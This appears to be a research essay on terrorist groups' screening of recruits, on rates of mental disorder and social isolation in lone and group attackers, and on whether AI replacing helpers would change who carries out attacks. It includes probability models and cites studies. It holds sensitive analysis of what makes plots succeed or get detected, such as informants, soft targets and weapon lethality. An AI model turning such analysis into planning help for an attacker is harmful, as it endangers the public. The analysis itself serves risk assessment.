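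Not all groups require a doctrine either. VOX-Pol's *Key takeaways from the Home Affairs Select Committee report* describes "Com networks", online groups made up mainly of teenage boys, which behave partly like gangs and partly like cults and practise nihilistic violence. One such network, 764, often requires people to commit violence or sexual extortion before they can join. Of the 12 people whom ISD linked to specific groups in 2025, three had ties to 764, one to the Zizians and one to the Order of Nine Angles. A 12-year-old in Wisconsin was arrested over a series of arsons that he believed would get him into a 764 offshoot called No Lives Matter. Groups like this require recruits to commit an act of violence but care much less about what they believe.

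## Why would groups contain fewer disordered and isolated people?

Most terrorist groups are more selective than 764, so the obvious explanation for the low rate of mental disorder among group members is recruitment screening, in which recruiters turn disturbed people away. There are at least three competing explanations.

| Explanation | How it would work | What researchers should find if it is right |
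|---|---|---|
| Groups reject unreliable people | Recruiters or members turn away anyone who seems unstable | More disorder among rejected applicants than among members, and more among members when a group badly needs people |
| Isolated people never get in | They do not meet members, or nobody takes to them | Lone attackers with few contacts and poor social skills, many of whom never applied to a group |
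| Membership steadies people, or hides their problems | Comradeship relieves distress, or illness in members goes unrecorded | Members who were as ill as lone attackers before they joined, or who turn out to be ill when a clinician examines them |
| Some people choose to act alone | They want to avoid informers and the police | Lone attackers who could have joined a group and are as stable and sociable as its members |

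A wish to avoid the police cannot explain why lone attackers have higher rates of mental disorder than group members. If many lone attackers were stable people who acted alone to avoid detection, the gap would be smaller. It could explain some of their isolation, since someone planning an attack in secret may stop seeing friends.

### Whom recruiters turn away

*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. In the model, people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer, but the organisation screens them and picks the best. Its members can therefore be reasonably well educated even though most volunteers are not. By the same reasoning, a low rate of mental disorder among members would be weak evidence of a low rate among people who wanted to join. However, the model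 deals with ability rather than mental disorder, and it shows only that screening could produce such a pattern.

Recruiters worry most about informers. In *The recruiter's dilemma*, Hegghammer (2013) studied al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006, using the group's magazines, films and biographies of dead members, as well as press interviews with captured ones. He argues that recruiters wanted people who were willing to fight, loyal and careful. Nobody can see these qualities directly, so recruiters looked for signs that a spy would find hard to fake. The best sign was having fought abroad, as at least 38 of the 69 best-known members had. A recruiter could check such a claim by steering the conversation towards battles, weapons and the songs and poems of the training camps. Someone who had never fought could still get in if a veteran vouched for him.

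None of this tests for mental illness, although a disturbed person might well do badly at it. One jihadist manual lists maturity, patience, tranquillity and the ability to keep secrets among 14 desirable qualities in a member. The main obstacle was social, because recruiters usually met newcomers at private gatherings and lectures that people attended through friends. A man with no friends in the movement had nobody to bring him along or vouch for him. A group that screens for trust will exclude isolated people whether or not it means to, which makes the first two explanations hard to separate.

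The Saudi branch also turned down people who offered to join over the internet. Its leaders apologised and encouraged them to form their own cells. In one account, a man became so frustrated at not finding collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. Nothing in Hegghammer's article suggests that he was ill. Conversely, at least three people joined the branch after preparing or carrying out attacks on their own or with friends.

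Some direct evidence shows groups rejecting people because of their mental state. Corner's slides quote a memoir by a man writing as Omar Nasiri, who trained in jihadist camps in Afghanistan in the 1990s. When a man arrived at the camp without a guide, the trainers handcuffed him and sent for a car to take him away because there was "something not right in his head". But they kept a jittery trainee with violent mood swings, though Nasiri thought they would have expelled anyone else for such behaviour. The screening for trust also failed, since Nasiri was spying for French intelligence.

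Corner also looked for selection in militants' autobiographies. Only 46.2% of the authors mentioned any recruitment process, and those who described psychological distress were about as likely to mention one as the others (p = .56). She concludes that researchers should stop assuming that groups don't recruit people with mental disorders. Her evidence shows that formal vetting is far from universal, but it cannot show whom groups refuse, because every author had been accepted. Rejected applicants rarely write memoirs, so researchers would need to study them directly.

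Corner and colleagues found that rates of mental disorder fell from lone actors to dyads to group members. Groups would produce this pattern if they screened out disordered people, but it would also occur if disordered people had fewer friends to plot with.

### Getting to know a group

Schuurman and Carthy provide the best evidence on isolation. They began with about 260 extremists and kept the 206 who had strong ties to the Western country where they lived and whose lives they could reconstruct in enough detail. Half of them, 45 lone actors and 58 group members from 12 countries, had taken part in planning, preparing or carrying out an attack. The sample leaves out people who travelled to the West solely to attack it, such as the 9/11 hijackers, and Westerners who went to fight for groups like the Islamic State.

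| While radicalising, unless stated | Lone actors | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Poor social skills, as others saw them | 26 of 42 (61.9%) | 12 of 52 (23.1%) |
| Average on a five-point isolation scale (lower means more isolated) | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| In a relationship | 9 of 45 (20%) | 37 of 57 (65%) |
| Raising children | 3 of 45 (6.7%) | 12 of 58 (20.7%) |
| Took part in non-violent activism | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 19 of 58 (32.8%) |
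| Average criminal history before and during radicalisation (0 to 4) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Identified with a movement active in prisons | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 48 of 53 (90.6%) |

The relationship figures come from the published percentages, because one of the printed counts appears to be a misprint.

The odds ratio for poor social skills is 5.4, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 13. The difference in isolation is 0.95 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average group member was less isolated than about 83% of the lone actors. In this sample, the social differences are much clearer than the difference in mental disorder.

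Schuurman and Carthy infer that acting alone may sometimes be a last resort for people whom no group would accept or who never came across one. They also interpret the figures on crime and prison as a matter of access to groups. Criminals and extremists often mix, and prison can introduce them to each other, so someone with a criminal record has more chances to join. Group members had longer criminal records than lone actors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if groups mainly wanted steady, law-abiding people.

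Some of the social gap may come from the way the researchers measured it. Most of the evidence was second-hand, and after a lone attack, neighbours may remember the attacker as a loner. Joining a group also gives a person company, so members will seem less isolated during radicalisation even if they were just as lonely before. The difference in social skills is harder to explain this way, since social skills probably change more slowly. Schuurman and Carthy also found no difference between the two samples in ties to law-abiding people, so the lone actors were not friendless.

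*A false dichotomy* reports a result that counts against the idea that mental disorder keeps people away from extremist movements. Among lone attackers, those with a mental illness were 18 times more likely than the others to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement. The figure is probably an odds ratio, and it must be based on only a few people. But someone whose partner belongs to a movement has surely met its members. If he still acts alone, rejection by the movement or his own choice is a better explanation than lack of contact.

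Corner's figures allow a rough estimate of how much isolation alone could explain. Of the 21 militants who described psychological distress before joining, 12 had been loners, compared with 2 of the 70 who described no distress. If a group had drawn on people like these 91 and excluded every loner without asking about mental health, the share with earlier distress would have dropped from 23% to 12% (9 of the remaining 77). That drop is enough to produce a gap like the one in the pooled studies, but not nearly enough for the ninefold difference in *A false dichotomy*. In reality, all 14 loners had joined a group, so no such rule applied to them.

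### Does membership steady people?

A lonely person who joins a group gains friends, a routine and a purpose. Some researchers think this protects members from mental illness, an idea known as social buffering.

The autobiographies offer little support for this explanation. Distress was twice as common during membership as before it. Six of the 21 people who had been distressed before joining reported no distress as members, so joining may have helped a few. Corner also states that 65% of those without earlier distress developed it as members, but that figure cannot be right if only 45.9% of all members were distressed. Distressed members were more likely to report burnout (52%, against 20% of the others) and trouble with living in secret (42% against 14%). The effects may last. *The relationship between mental health problems and terrorism*, by CREST, a British research centre on security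 threats, notes that former paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland have extensive mental health problems, though prison and the conflict may be to blame.

In Schuurman and Carthy's sample, most of the difference between lone actors and group members already existed before radicalisation began. This is another difficulty for the idea that membership keeps people well, because if it did, future group members should have been as disordered as future lone actors before they joined.

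Groups may hide mental illness without relieving it. A depressed man with a bed in a safe house and a simple job to do can seem to be coping, and his comrades have reasons not to mention his condition to outsiders. If this is common, clinicians who examine group members should find more psychological problems than appear in press reports, as Merari's team did.

### Choosing to act alone

Avoiding a group makes it easier to keep a plan secret, and some movements recommend acting alone. In 2004 the head of al-Qaeda's Saudi branch told supporters who were asking for permission to act not to wait for it. Schuurman and Carthy cite earlier research which found that the decision to act alone does not always come from a wish to avoid detection, though it may in some cases.

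Nobody has counted how many lone actors avoided groups for security reasons. The most likely candidates in Schuurman and Carthy's sample are the 16 of 42 lone actors whose social skills seemed normal or good. However, some of them may have had no group nearby, and socially awkward people can also avoid groups because they fear informers. Attackers' own explanations are not much help, because it is less embarrassing to claim to have worked alone for security than to admit being unwanted.

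### One cause, two kinds of attacker

Comparing people who attacked for the same cause removes differences between ideologies. In the small survey of attackers linked to the Islamic State, instability was reported in 34.4% of the undirected attackers and none of the directed ones. The researchers required a reported history of treatment, or treatment or a diagnosis after the attack, and did not count relatives' remarks about erratic behaviour.

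This is weaker evidence of screening than it first appears, because only about 15 of the attackers acted under direction, and nine of them attacked Paris together and five attacked Brussels. If 34.4% of directed attackers were unstable, the chance of finding none among 15 independent cases would be about 1 in 560. Counting each of the three directed plots as one case raises that chance to an unremarkable 28%. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two figures.

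The press reports also gave little detail, which probably widened the gap. The authorities did not treat some of the undirected attacks as terrorism, and those attackers may have shouted "Allahu akbar" only because people associate the phrase with attacks. Counting these men raises the rate of disorder among undirected attackers but does not show whom the Islamic State would have refused.

Not every undirected attacker was turned away by the group. Adel Kermiche, who killed a priest in Normandy with an accomplice in July 2016, had twice tried to reach Syria the year before and had been jailed for it. Psychological reports at his trial pointed to mental health problems. But as far as anyone knows, the authorities kept him from joining the Islamic State, not the group itself.

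The Islamic State does not seem to have kept troubled people out altogether. CREST reports above-average rates of severe disorders, including schizophrenia, among jihadists and foreign fighters, and a senior London police officer said that the group was trying to recruit people with mental health issues. Both reports are compatible with the survey if the group would accept almost anyone as a fighter, or encourage almost anyone from a distance, but was careful about whom it sent to attack Europe.

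### Bombers, organisers and other militants

Merari's study of Palestinian prisoners is the best evidence that groups match people to roles. It compared 15 would-be suicide bombers with 12 men jailed for other political violence, who were similar in age, education, marital status, time in jail and organisation. According to *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2010), an Arabic-speaking clinical psychologist interviewed the prisoners, who also completed a shortened personality questionnaire and two tests in which they made up stories about pictures and drew a house, a tree and a person.

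| Assessment | Would-be bombers (15) | Other militants (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant-dependent personality disorder | 9 (60%) | 2 (17%) |
| Depressive symptoms | 8 (53%) | 1 (8%) |
| Suicidal tendencies | 6 (40%) | 0 |
| Impulsive and unstable tendencies | 4 (27%) | 8 (67%) |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0 | 3 (25%) |

People with an avoidant-dependent personality fear criticism and let others decide for them, which can be useful to a group. One would-be bomber, Salah, at first refused to carry out a suicide attack because he did not want to die. But he had difficulty saying no, and he agreed after a recruiter took him for a walk every evening, introduced him to a commander and offered his family $25,000.

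In *Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"*, Merari, Fighel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 14 organisers of suicide attacks, who had prepared 52 attacks between them. Nine said they were unwilling to carry out such an attack themselves. "Every one has his role," said one. In psychological tests, the organisers showed more inner strength than the would-be bombers, but also more impulsiveness and emotional instability.

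Most of the organisers said they would reject anyone who was mentally unstable or who wanted to die for personal reasons. Yet the psychologists saw suicidal tendencies in six of the 15 men whom such organisers had accepted. Perhaps the organisers said what sounded respectable. Most of them also insisted that all the bombers had volunteered without being asked, while court records show that recruiters had approached 46% of the candidates for whom the method of recruitment was clear. Or the organisers may have been unable to tell who was suicidal, since they usually met a candidate only two or three times to avoid Israeli intelligence. Fear of informers makes groups careful about whom they trust, but it can also leave them little time to notice that a man is depressed.

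Almost all the organisers also preferred bombers who were not members for security reasons, because the Israelis would not recognise them. Seven of the 15 bombers had no previous tie to the organisation. Many of these men were closer to solo actors than to ordinary group members, so their problems fit the intermediate rate of disorder that Corner and colleagues found among solo actors.

McCauley and Moskalenko call the test results both the most interesting and the weakest material in Merari's book. The tests covered only a few prisoners, all Palestinian. A personality disorder has to cause distress or interfere with a person's life, and none of the would-be bombers had sought help. About half of the bombers had also volunteered, which is hard to reconcile with a passive, dependent personality.

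The 12 other militants are as relevant to the question of screening as the bombers. Eight seemed impulsive and unstable, and three had psychopathic tendencies. These traits are not necessarily disorders, but the men had got in even though a recruiter looking for patience and tranquillity would hardly choose them.

### How strong would the filter have to be?

Suppose that 25% of the people willing to join a group have a mental disorder, while only 3.4% of members do, as in *A false dichotomy*. Out of 1,000 willing people, 250 have a disorder and 750 do not. If one in ten of the 750 gets in, the group has 75 members without a disorder. For 3.4% of all members to have one, it needs between two and three more people (2.64, to be exact), who must come from the 250. Their chance of getting in is 2.64/250, or about 1%, compared with 10% for everyone else. People with a disorder are therefore about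 a tenth as likely to get in. The ratio stays the same whatever share of the 750 the group admits:

(0.034/0.966) ÷ (0.25/0.75) = 0.106

The calculation assumes that researchers have found nearly all the illness among members, that they used the same standard for both percentages, and that membership neither causes nor cures disorders. It also assumes that 25% of willing people have a disorder, a rate nobody has measured. That rate is close to common estimates for the general public, but people drawn to political violence may differ. The table gives the relative chance of getting in under other assumptions.

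| Willing people with a disorder | 3.4% of members have one | 10% of members | 20.5% of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.46 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 36% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The 10% column roughly matches the British figure for group actors. The pooled rate for terrorists other than lone attackers is 20.5%, which includes psychological problems. The estimates range from a very strict filter to none at all, depending mostly on how much illness researchers have missed among group members. The 10% column is close to the strict end.

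"Getting in" also covers every step between wanting to join and belonging, so a ratio of a tenth could arise without recruiters spotting and rejecting nine disturbed applicants in ten. Suppose a person has to meet a member, befriend him and persuade him to vouch. If people with a disorder were 47% as likely as others to manage each step, they would be about a tenth as likely to manage all three (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.104), even if nobody in the group had thought about mental health. This seems more plausible than strict vetting, given how few militants recall being vetted.

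### Groups that accepted troubled people

White supremacist groups are the clearest exception to the rule that groups keep disturbed people out. CREST reports disproportionately high rates of mental health problems among their members, and says that some groups may accept people with disorders because of their capacity for violence. One former recruiter quoted by Corner said his group would usually take people who were "51% mentally stable and 49% wacko". Another said his group had looked for "broken people", such as street children and addicts, to draw into a substitute family. Both recruiters described limits, and the first said his group did not want people with obvious disabilities or anyone who was too much to handle.

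Corner cites a study of American white supremacists in which 32% had experienced distress before or during involvement, 44% reported suicidal thoughts and 58% had abused drugs or alcohol. These figures cover much more than diagnosed disorders, but they are still surprisingly high compared with the 7.6% rate of mental illness that Gruenewald and colleagues found, using public sources, among American far-right killers who had acted with others. The groups may have kept troubled members away from killings, or the press may have missed most of the killers' problems.

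A group's standards can also change over time. Bloom argues in *Constructing Expertise* that terrorist groups alternate between needing large numbers of recruits and needing skilled ones. A group trying to hold territory will probably take recruits it would have refused a few years earlier. If so, studies of even a single organisation will find different rates of disorder depending on when the members they examine joined.

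Aum Shinrikyo is a different kind of exception. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was heading for an apocalyptic war, and the sect attracted thousands of followers, including the scientists who made its nerve gas. These followers were not necessarily disordered, and the skilled members would have passed many tests of ability and discipline. A group can therefore screen out unreliable people and still pursue an aim that almost everyone outside it would find mad. Screening also does not apply to founders such as Asahara, who need followers but do not have to get past a recruiter.

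## Does acting alone, or having a disorder, make an attacker less capable?

Screening by groups prevents violence only if some of the people they turn away could carry out an attack. If none could, losing that screening would change little, because nearly all of them would fail, whether they tried alone or with AI in place of helpers. A disorder does not seem to rule out careful planning. Acting alone is a serious handicap in a complicated attack, but much less of one in a simple attack.

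### Planning with a disorder

In *A false dichotomy*, Corner and Gill also compared lone attackers with and without a mental disorder. Their Combating Terrorism Center article reports that those with a disorder were at least as likely to prepare in purposeful ways. They were more likely to seek approval for their plans, stockpile weapons, train, choose their targets selectively and claim responsibility. They were also more likely to carry out the attack and to kill or injure someone. CREST's *Mental disorder in terrorism, mass murder and violence* describes a similar pattern among mass murderers, with very little difference in planning between those with and without a mental illness.

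Ted Kaczynski kept up such planning for seventeen years while evading the FBI. A court-appointed psychiatrist later gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, which he rejected. At the other extreme, Muhaydin Mire attacked passengers at a London underground station with a bread knife in 2015 and injured three. He had a history of paranoia and delusions, and his family had tried to get him into hospital a month earlier.

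The finding that attackers with a disorder did more harm is weaker than the finding about preparation, because reporters are more likely to discover the psychiatric history of a killer than of a man whose plan failed. CNA's database had the same limitation. In *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025) found that 51% of the attackers with a mental health problem had killed or injured someone, compared with 35% of the others. But they counted people with missing information as having no mental health problem, and could rule one out for only 32 of 319 people. Once they allowed for the missing information, the difference was no longer significant. They also counted anyone who expected to die in the attack as having a mental health problem, which could itself link their measure to deadlier attacks.

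These comparisons also include only people who got as far as an attack or a serious plan, so they leave out anyone too ill to organise one. Disorder may therefore reduce the average person's ability to plan an attack even though it makes no visible difference among attackers. That would reduce the number of capable people with a disorder, but not to zero, and even a few are enough to matter.

### Who completes the plan?

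In England and Wales, 30% of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40% of people in pairs and 41% of group actors, according to *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers*. Police and security services stopped most of the plots in all three categories.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 of 44 lone attackers and 32 of 79 group actors. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23 times in 100. Even this overstates the evidence for a difference, because members of one cell succeed or fail together and so are not independent cases. The sample also leaves out attackers who died, including the four men who killed 52 people on London's transport system in July 2005 and Khalid Masood, who acted alone and killed five at Westminster in 2017. Nobody knows which way such omissions bias the comparison. Kenyon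 and colleagues found no difference in professionals' ratings of the risk posed by the three kinds of attacker.

American figures do not settle the matter either. In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) studied violent extremist plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. They counted each person in each plot separately, which gave 1,532 cases. They classed a case as successful if the attacker used a weapon, whether or not it hurt anyone. By that standard, 30% succeeded. The attacker achieved what they intended in 19% of cases. The table shows how some features of a plot changed the odds of success when the others stayed the same.

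| Feature | Odds ratio for success |
|---|---|
| Plotter acted alone | 2.14 (not significant) |
| Each additional connection to another extremist | 1.26 |
| Plotter tried to recruit others | 0.18 |
| Plotter expressed a threat beforehand | 0.21 |
| An informant knew of the plot | 0.07 |
| A member of the public tipped off the police | 0.08 |
| Target was "soft", such as a business or private citizens | 3.00 |
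| Plot was a bombing or an assassination | 0.18 |

The 95% interval for acting alone runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage. For achieving the attacker's aims, the odds ratio was 0.71, which was also not significant. Both figures come from comparing lone attackers with people who had recruited just as much and were as likely to have an informant around them. The comparison therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of acting alone, which is not having to recruit.

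Connections to other extremists helped plotters, but recruiting hurt them. This may be because a plotter can learn from other extremists without telling them his plan, but has to reveal it to recruit someone. An informant can still approach a lone plotter by offering to help.

Whether a lone attacker or a group is more likely to succeed depends on how complicated the attack is. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows about a plot has a 10% chance of giving it away. A lone attacker then keeps it secret 90% of the time, and a group of nine does so 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If the attack is so simple that anyone can do it, the lone attacker succeeds more than twice as often. If it is complicated, and one person would get it right 10% of the time and nine people 50% of the time, the lone attacker succeeds 9% of the time and the group 19%.

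Schuurman and Carthy cite earlier research that fits this reasoning. Lone attackers' plots tend to be simpler and need less preparation, and they reach the point of attack more often than group plots, which are potentially deadlier but easier to detect.

### Who kills more?

Group attacks kill more people on average than lone attacks in most countries, but lone attacks kill more in the United States. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Across those countries, the average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many, as Phillips describes in Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016). For the United States, McBride and colleagues quote a later version of his estimate, that a lone attack causes 124% more deaths than one by an unknown group attacker.

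CNA's results match Phillips's for the United States. McBride and colleagues divided the attackers into four equal groups by affiliation score. The second row of the table is calculated from their averages and leaves out the man who shot at a music festival in Las Vegas in 2017.

| Affiliation | Average deaths | Average deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| Lowest quarter without Las Vegas | about 1 | about 3.9 |
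| Second quarter | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Highest quarter | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The Las Vegas gunman killed 60 people, and his attack caused 927 deaths and injuries in total. He must be in the lowest quarter for affiliation, because each of the other quarters has fewer than 200 casualties in total. The FBI never established his motive, so it is doubtful whether his attack was terrorism. Without him, deaths still fall as affiliation rises, but the difference between the two lowest quarters is small.

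The remaining difference may reflect attackers' aims more than their abilities. When McBride and colleagues looked only at attacks that hurt someone, deaths no longer differed significantly by affiliation, although the least affiliated attackers still caused more deaths and injuries combined than those in the two most affiliated quarters. Many highly affiliated attackers were environmental and animal-rights extremists who attacked property, and the 37 people who attacked for that cause did not kill or injure anyone. An article on an LSE blog objects to such comparisons because some movements deliberately avoid killing, and a group that burns down an empty laboratory may be capable of killing people. McBride and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turner and colleagues that addresses this problem by comparing only attackers who meant to kill. Among those attackers in the United States, the ones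 who acted alone still carried out more severe attacks.

The way CNA filled gaps in its data is another reason for caution. When information about an attacker's ties was missing, the researchers substituted the most common answer among lethal attackers if his attack was lethal, and among non-lethal attackers if it was not. A poorly documented attacker's affiliation score therefore depends partly on whether his attack was lethal, which could create some of the relationship they were testing for.

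### Why the United States differs

Phillips attributes the American exception to strong counterterrorism policing, which makes organised attacks hard to carry out because the authorities can monitor communications and the FBI can follow an organisation across state lines. An attacker who tells nobody is harder to find. The effect of informants in the study by Jensen and colleagues supports this explanation, as do two long-term trends. The share of extremist plots that succeeded fell from 48.4% in the 1990s to 25.4% in the most recent decade, while lone attackers' share of all plots rose from 37.7% to 71%. Other changes over those decades could have contributed to both trends.

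Britain is hard to explain by policing alone. Its security services are also effective, but its lone attackers seem, if anything, to complete their plans less often than groups do. One difference is that guns are much harder to get there. Phillips suggests access to high-capacity weapons as a reason why American lone attackers kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere. A gun lets one person kill many others without help, so being alone is less of a disadvantage where guns are easy to buy.

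A larger set of cases also suggests that weapons matter. Cengiz and Karademir found that the 923 lone attacks they studied killed an average of about one person each, and that only 28% killed anyone. Knife attacks were the most common and often caused minor injuries or none. Attacks with rifles, explosives or vehicles were rarer and more lethal.

The choice of cases also affects the results, because most attacks kill nobody and a few very deadly ones largely determine any average. Phillips counted attacks, including many by European groups in the 1970s and 1980s, while CNA counted attackers from 2001 onwards. CNA left out Islamist extremists. Including them would have made groups look far deadlier because of the 9/11 hijackers, and lone attackers far deadlier because of Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. CNA also left out 237 attacks by unidentified perpetrators. The averages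 vary even for the same countries. War on the Rocks reports Ramón Spaaij's figures as 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per terrorist attack of any kind, a wider gap than Phillips found.

### What a lone attacker lacks

A group can divide the work. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* points out that a lone attacker has to choose the target, plan, gather supplies, carry out the attack and arrange any escape by himself. Some never come close to carrying out an attack. In 2003, Dwight Watson drove a tractor into a pond near the National Mall in Washington and threatened to set off explosives, but he surrendered after two days and was found to have no weapons.

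A lone attacker can partly make up for missing labour by taking more time, and for missing funds by using savings. Anders Breivik prepared for years and paid for his attacks with his own money and credit cards. Specialist skill is harder to replace, but the deadliest part of his attack needed less of it. His shooting on the island of Utøya took far less technical work than the bomb he had set off earlier that day in Oslo, yet it killed 69 people and the bomb killed eight, according to the Chatham House account.

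A lone attacker also has nobody to notice his mistakes. Kaczynski sent his first bomb in 1978 but killed nobody until 1985. A group with an experienced bomb-maker would probably have killed someone much sooner, but a less careful man working alone would have been caught long before then. Advice from a distance does not always help. Mohammad Daleel, who had twice attempted suicide, was in contact with a suspected Islamic State handler when he blew himself up in Ansbach, Germany, in 2016. He killed nobody else, and investigators believe he set off the bomb by accident.

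Many lone attackers make the more basic mistake of telling other people too much. McBride and colleagues cite another 2017 study by Schuurman and colleagues, in which 86% of lone actors had told others about their extremist beliefs, 58% had indicated that they were involved in violence, and 26% had shared specific details of their plans. CNA found that attackers with stronger group affiliations were slightly more likely to reveal their intentions, even though an accomplice might have told them to keep quiet.

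### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

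If the FBI was right, Ivins did not need recruits. He had worked on anthrax for two decades, and his employer supplied the laboratory, the materials and a legitimate reason to use them, advantages that most lone attackers lack. In 2011 an expert panel that had reviewed his psychiatric records reported that he had a long history of mental illness. It concluded that this history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, but that the army had not looked into it properly. So his employer had screened him, much as a terrorist group might screen a recruit, and the screening had failed. The panel's chairman was a long-standing FBI consultant, which is a reason to treat the panel's support for the FBI's conclusion with some care.

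The case against Ivins was circumstantial. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his charge and noted that he had worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory before the letters were mailed. But other people had access to material from the flask, and no witness or physical evidence placed him at the postbox in New Jersey. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores in the time available without anyone noticing. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement worth $5.8 million.

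The motive is also uncertain. The letters contained jihadist slogans, but the FBI suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on. That would make the attack only partly political. Doubts about Ivins's guilt do not make an amateur attacker likely, because the spores belonged to a strain used in research laboratories.

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than any lone attacker, and its members included trained scientists. The group tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

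## Who acts when a plan no longer needs recruits?

If Bruce Ivins did send the anthrax letters, he never had to ask anyone for help. Most people with an ambitious plan for violence do have to ask, and anyone they ask can refuse or go to the police. A simple model illustrates how strongly this could affect which plans survive, though nobody has measured the probabilities in it.

### Ten chances to say no

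Suppose a plan needs k recruits, each of whom refuses or reports it with probability r. If one refusal or report ends the plan and the recruits decide independently, the plan survives with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The table compares a plan whose aim repels one person in ten with a plan whose aim repels half.

| Recruits needed | Survival if the aim repels one in ten | Survival if the aim repels half | Ratio |
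|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 357 to 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.1% | 19 to 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Each recruit multiplies the ratio by 1.8, so ten of them turn a modest difference in how people react into an enormous one.

Needing fewer recruits changes the mix of people who act. Suppose 1,000 people each have a plan. 900 of the plans have aims that repel one person in ten, and the other 100 have aims that repel half. If every plan needs ten recruits, about 314 of the 900 plans survive and practically none of the 100, so only about one surviving plan in 3,200 has the more repellent aim. With one recruit the share is one in 17, and with none it is one in ten.

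Removing the need for recruits therefore makes the repellent plans about a thousand times as common and the others nearly three times as common. But most of the additional plans (586 of 686) still come from people with the more acceptable aim. The share of repellent plans also can't rise above one in ten, because only one in ten of the people who had a plan to begin with had a repellent one. If AI removed the need for recruits, people whom no group would have followed could go from almost none of the attackers to a noticeable minority.

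Recruits may also refuse because of the organiser rather than his aim. Here too, a small difference in each recruit's willingness can have a large effect. If each of ten recruits is 79% as likely to agree to work with a visibly disturbed man as with anyone else, he is only about a tenth as likely to win over all ten. Evidence that groups screen prospective members supports this only indirectly, because it doesn't cover organisers looking for followers.

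The rate of mental disorder among lone attackers could even fall. Suppose there are 50 lone attackers, 20 of whom (40%) have a disorder, and 100 group members, three of whom do. If all the group members started acting alone, 23 of the 150 lone attackers (15%) would have a disorder. Attacks by people whom groups had turned away would push the rate up again, but it would take many such people to return it to 40%. So the rate could fall even if AI had enabled more people with disorders to attack.

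### Where the model goes wrong

The ratio of 357 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that a single refusal ends the plan. In practice, an organiser who is refused can ask somebody else, as long as the first person keeps quiet. Suppose that only one in five of those who refuse reports him, and that he never runs out of people to ask. For each recruit, he keeps asking until someone agrees or reports him. Someone agrees first 97.8% of the time if his aim repels one person in ten (0.9/0.92), and 83.3% of the time if it repels half (0.5/0.6). His chance of finding ten recruits without being reported is therefore 80% in the first case and 16% in the second, a ratio of only 5 to 1.

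Refusals are not independent either. Organisers tend to approach friends, relatives and members of their own movement, and each person who agrees makes it easier for the next to agree. In an extreme case, an aim might repel everybody in half of all social circles and nobody in the other half. It would still repel half of the population, but an organiser in a receptive circle could recruit ten people as easily as one. An organiser who needs ten recruits would therefore find them 50% of the time, rather than the 0.1% expected if refusals were independent.

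Two people who live cut off from others sometimes come to share a delusion, usually because one dominates the other, and a sect can reach a similar state on a larger scale. Having to get such people's consent stops few plans.

Helpers who don't know a plan's aim can't object to it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they had thought they were taking part in a television prank. Other helpers know the aim but take part because someone threatens them.

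The model also counts only how many plans survive, and a surviving plan can still fail. Recruits bring skills and labour. If recruits disappear and nothing replaces them, many more people will be free to try something they can't do. AI matters to the argument only as far as it supplies those skills and that labour.

Some lone attackers have minor help, and the Israeli think tank JISS (2025) gives buying materials and finding information as examples. A chatbot can take over finding information much more easily than buying materials.

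### More people who could act

AI could also increase the number of people able to carry out a given attack, whatever happens to recruitment. If n people could each do it, and each independently does so with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that one capable person in a million would carry out a particular kind of attack in a given year, a figure chosen only for the example. If 10,000 people are capable of it, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1%. If a million are, it is 63%, and if five million are, it is 99.3%. The chance rises even though nobody has become more violent. Halving the rate of one in a million helps little when many people are capable. With five million, the chance falls only from 99.3% to 92%.

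The formula wrongly assumes that people are all alike and act independently. One attack can inspire others. Someone who spends twenty years learning a dangerous skill also has colleagues and an employer who might notice that something is wrong, while someone who gets the same ability from a machine may not. The newly capable people could therefore have a higher p than the old experts, or a lower one if the experts had been drawn to the subject for bad reasons.

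Two well-known arguments use this formula or something close to it, and people sometimes confuse both with the claim about disorder and grievance.

### The unilateralist's curse

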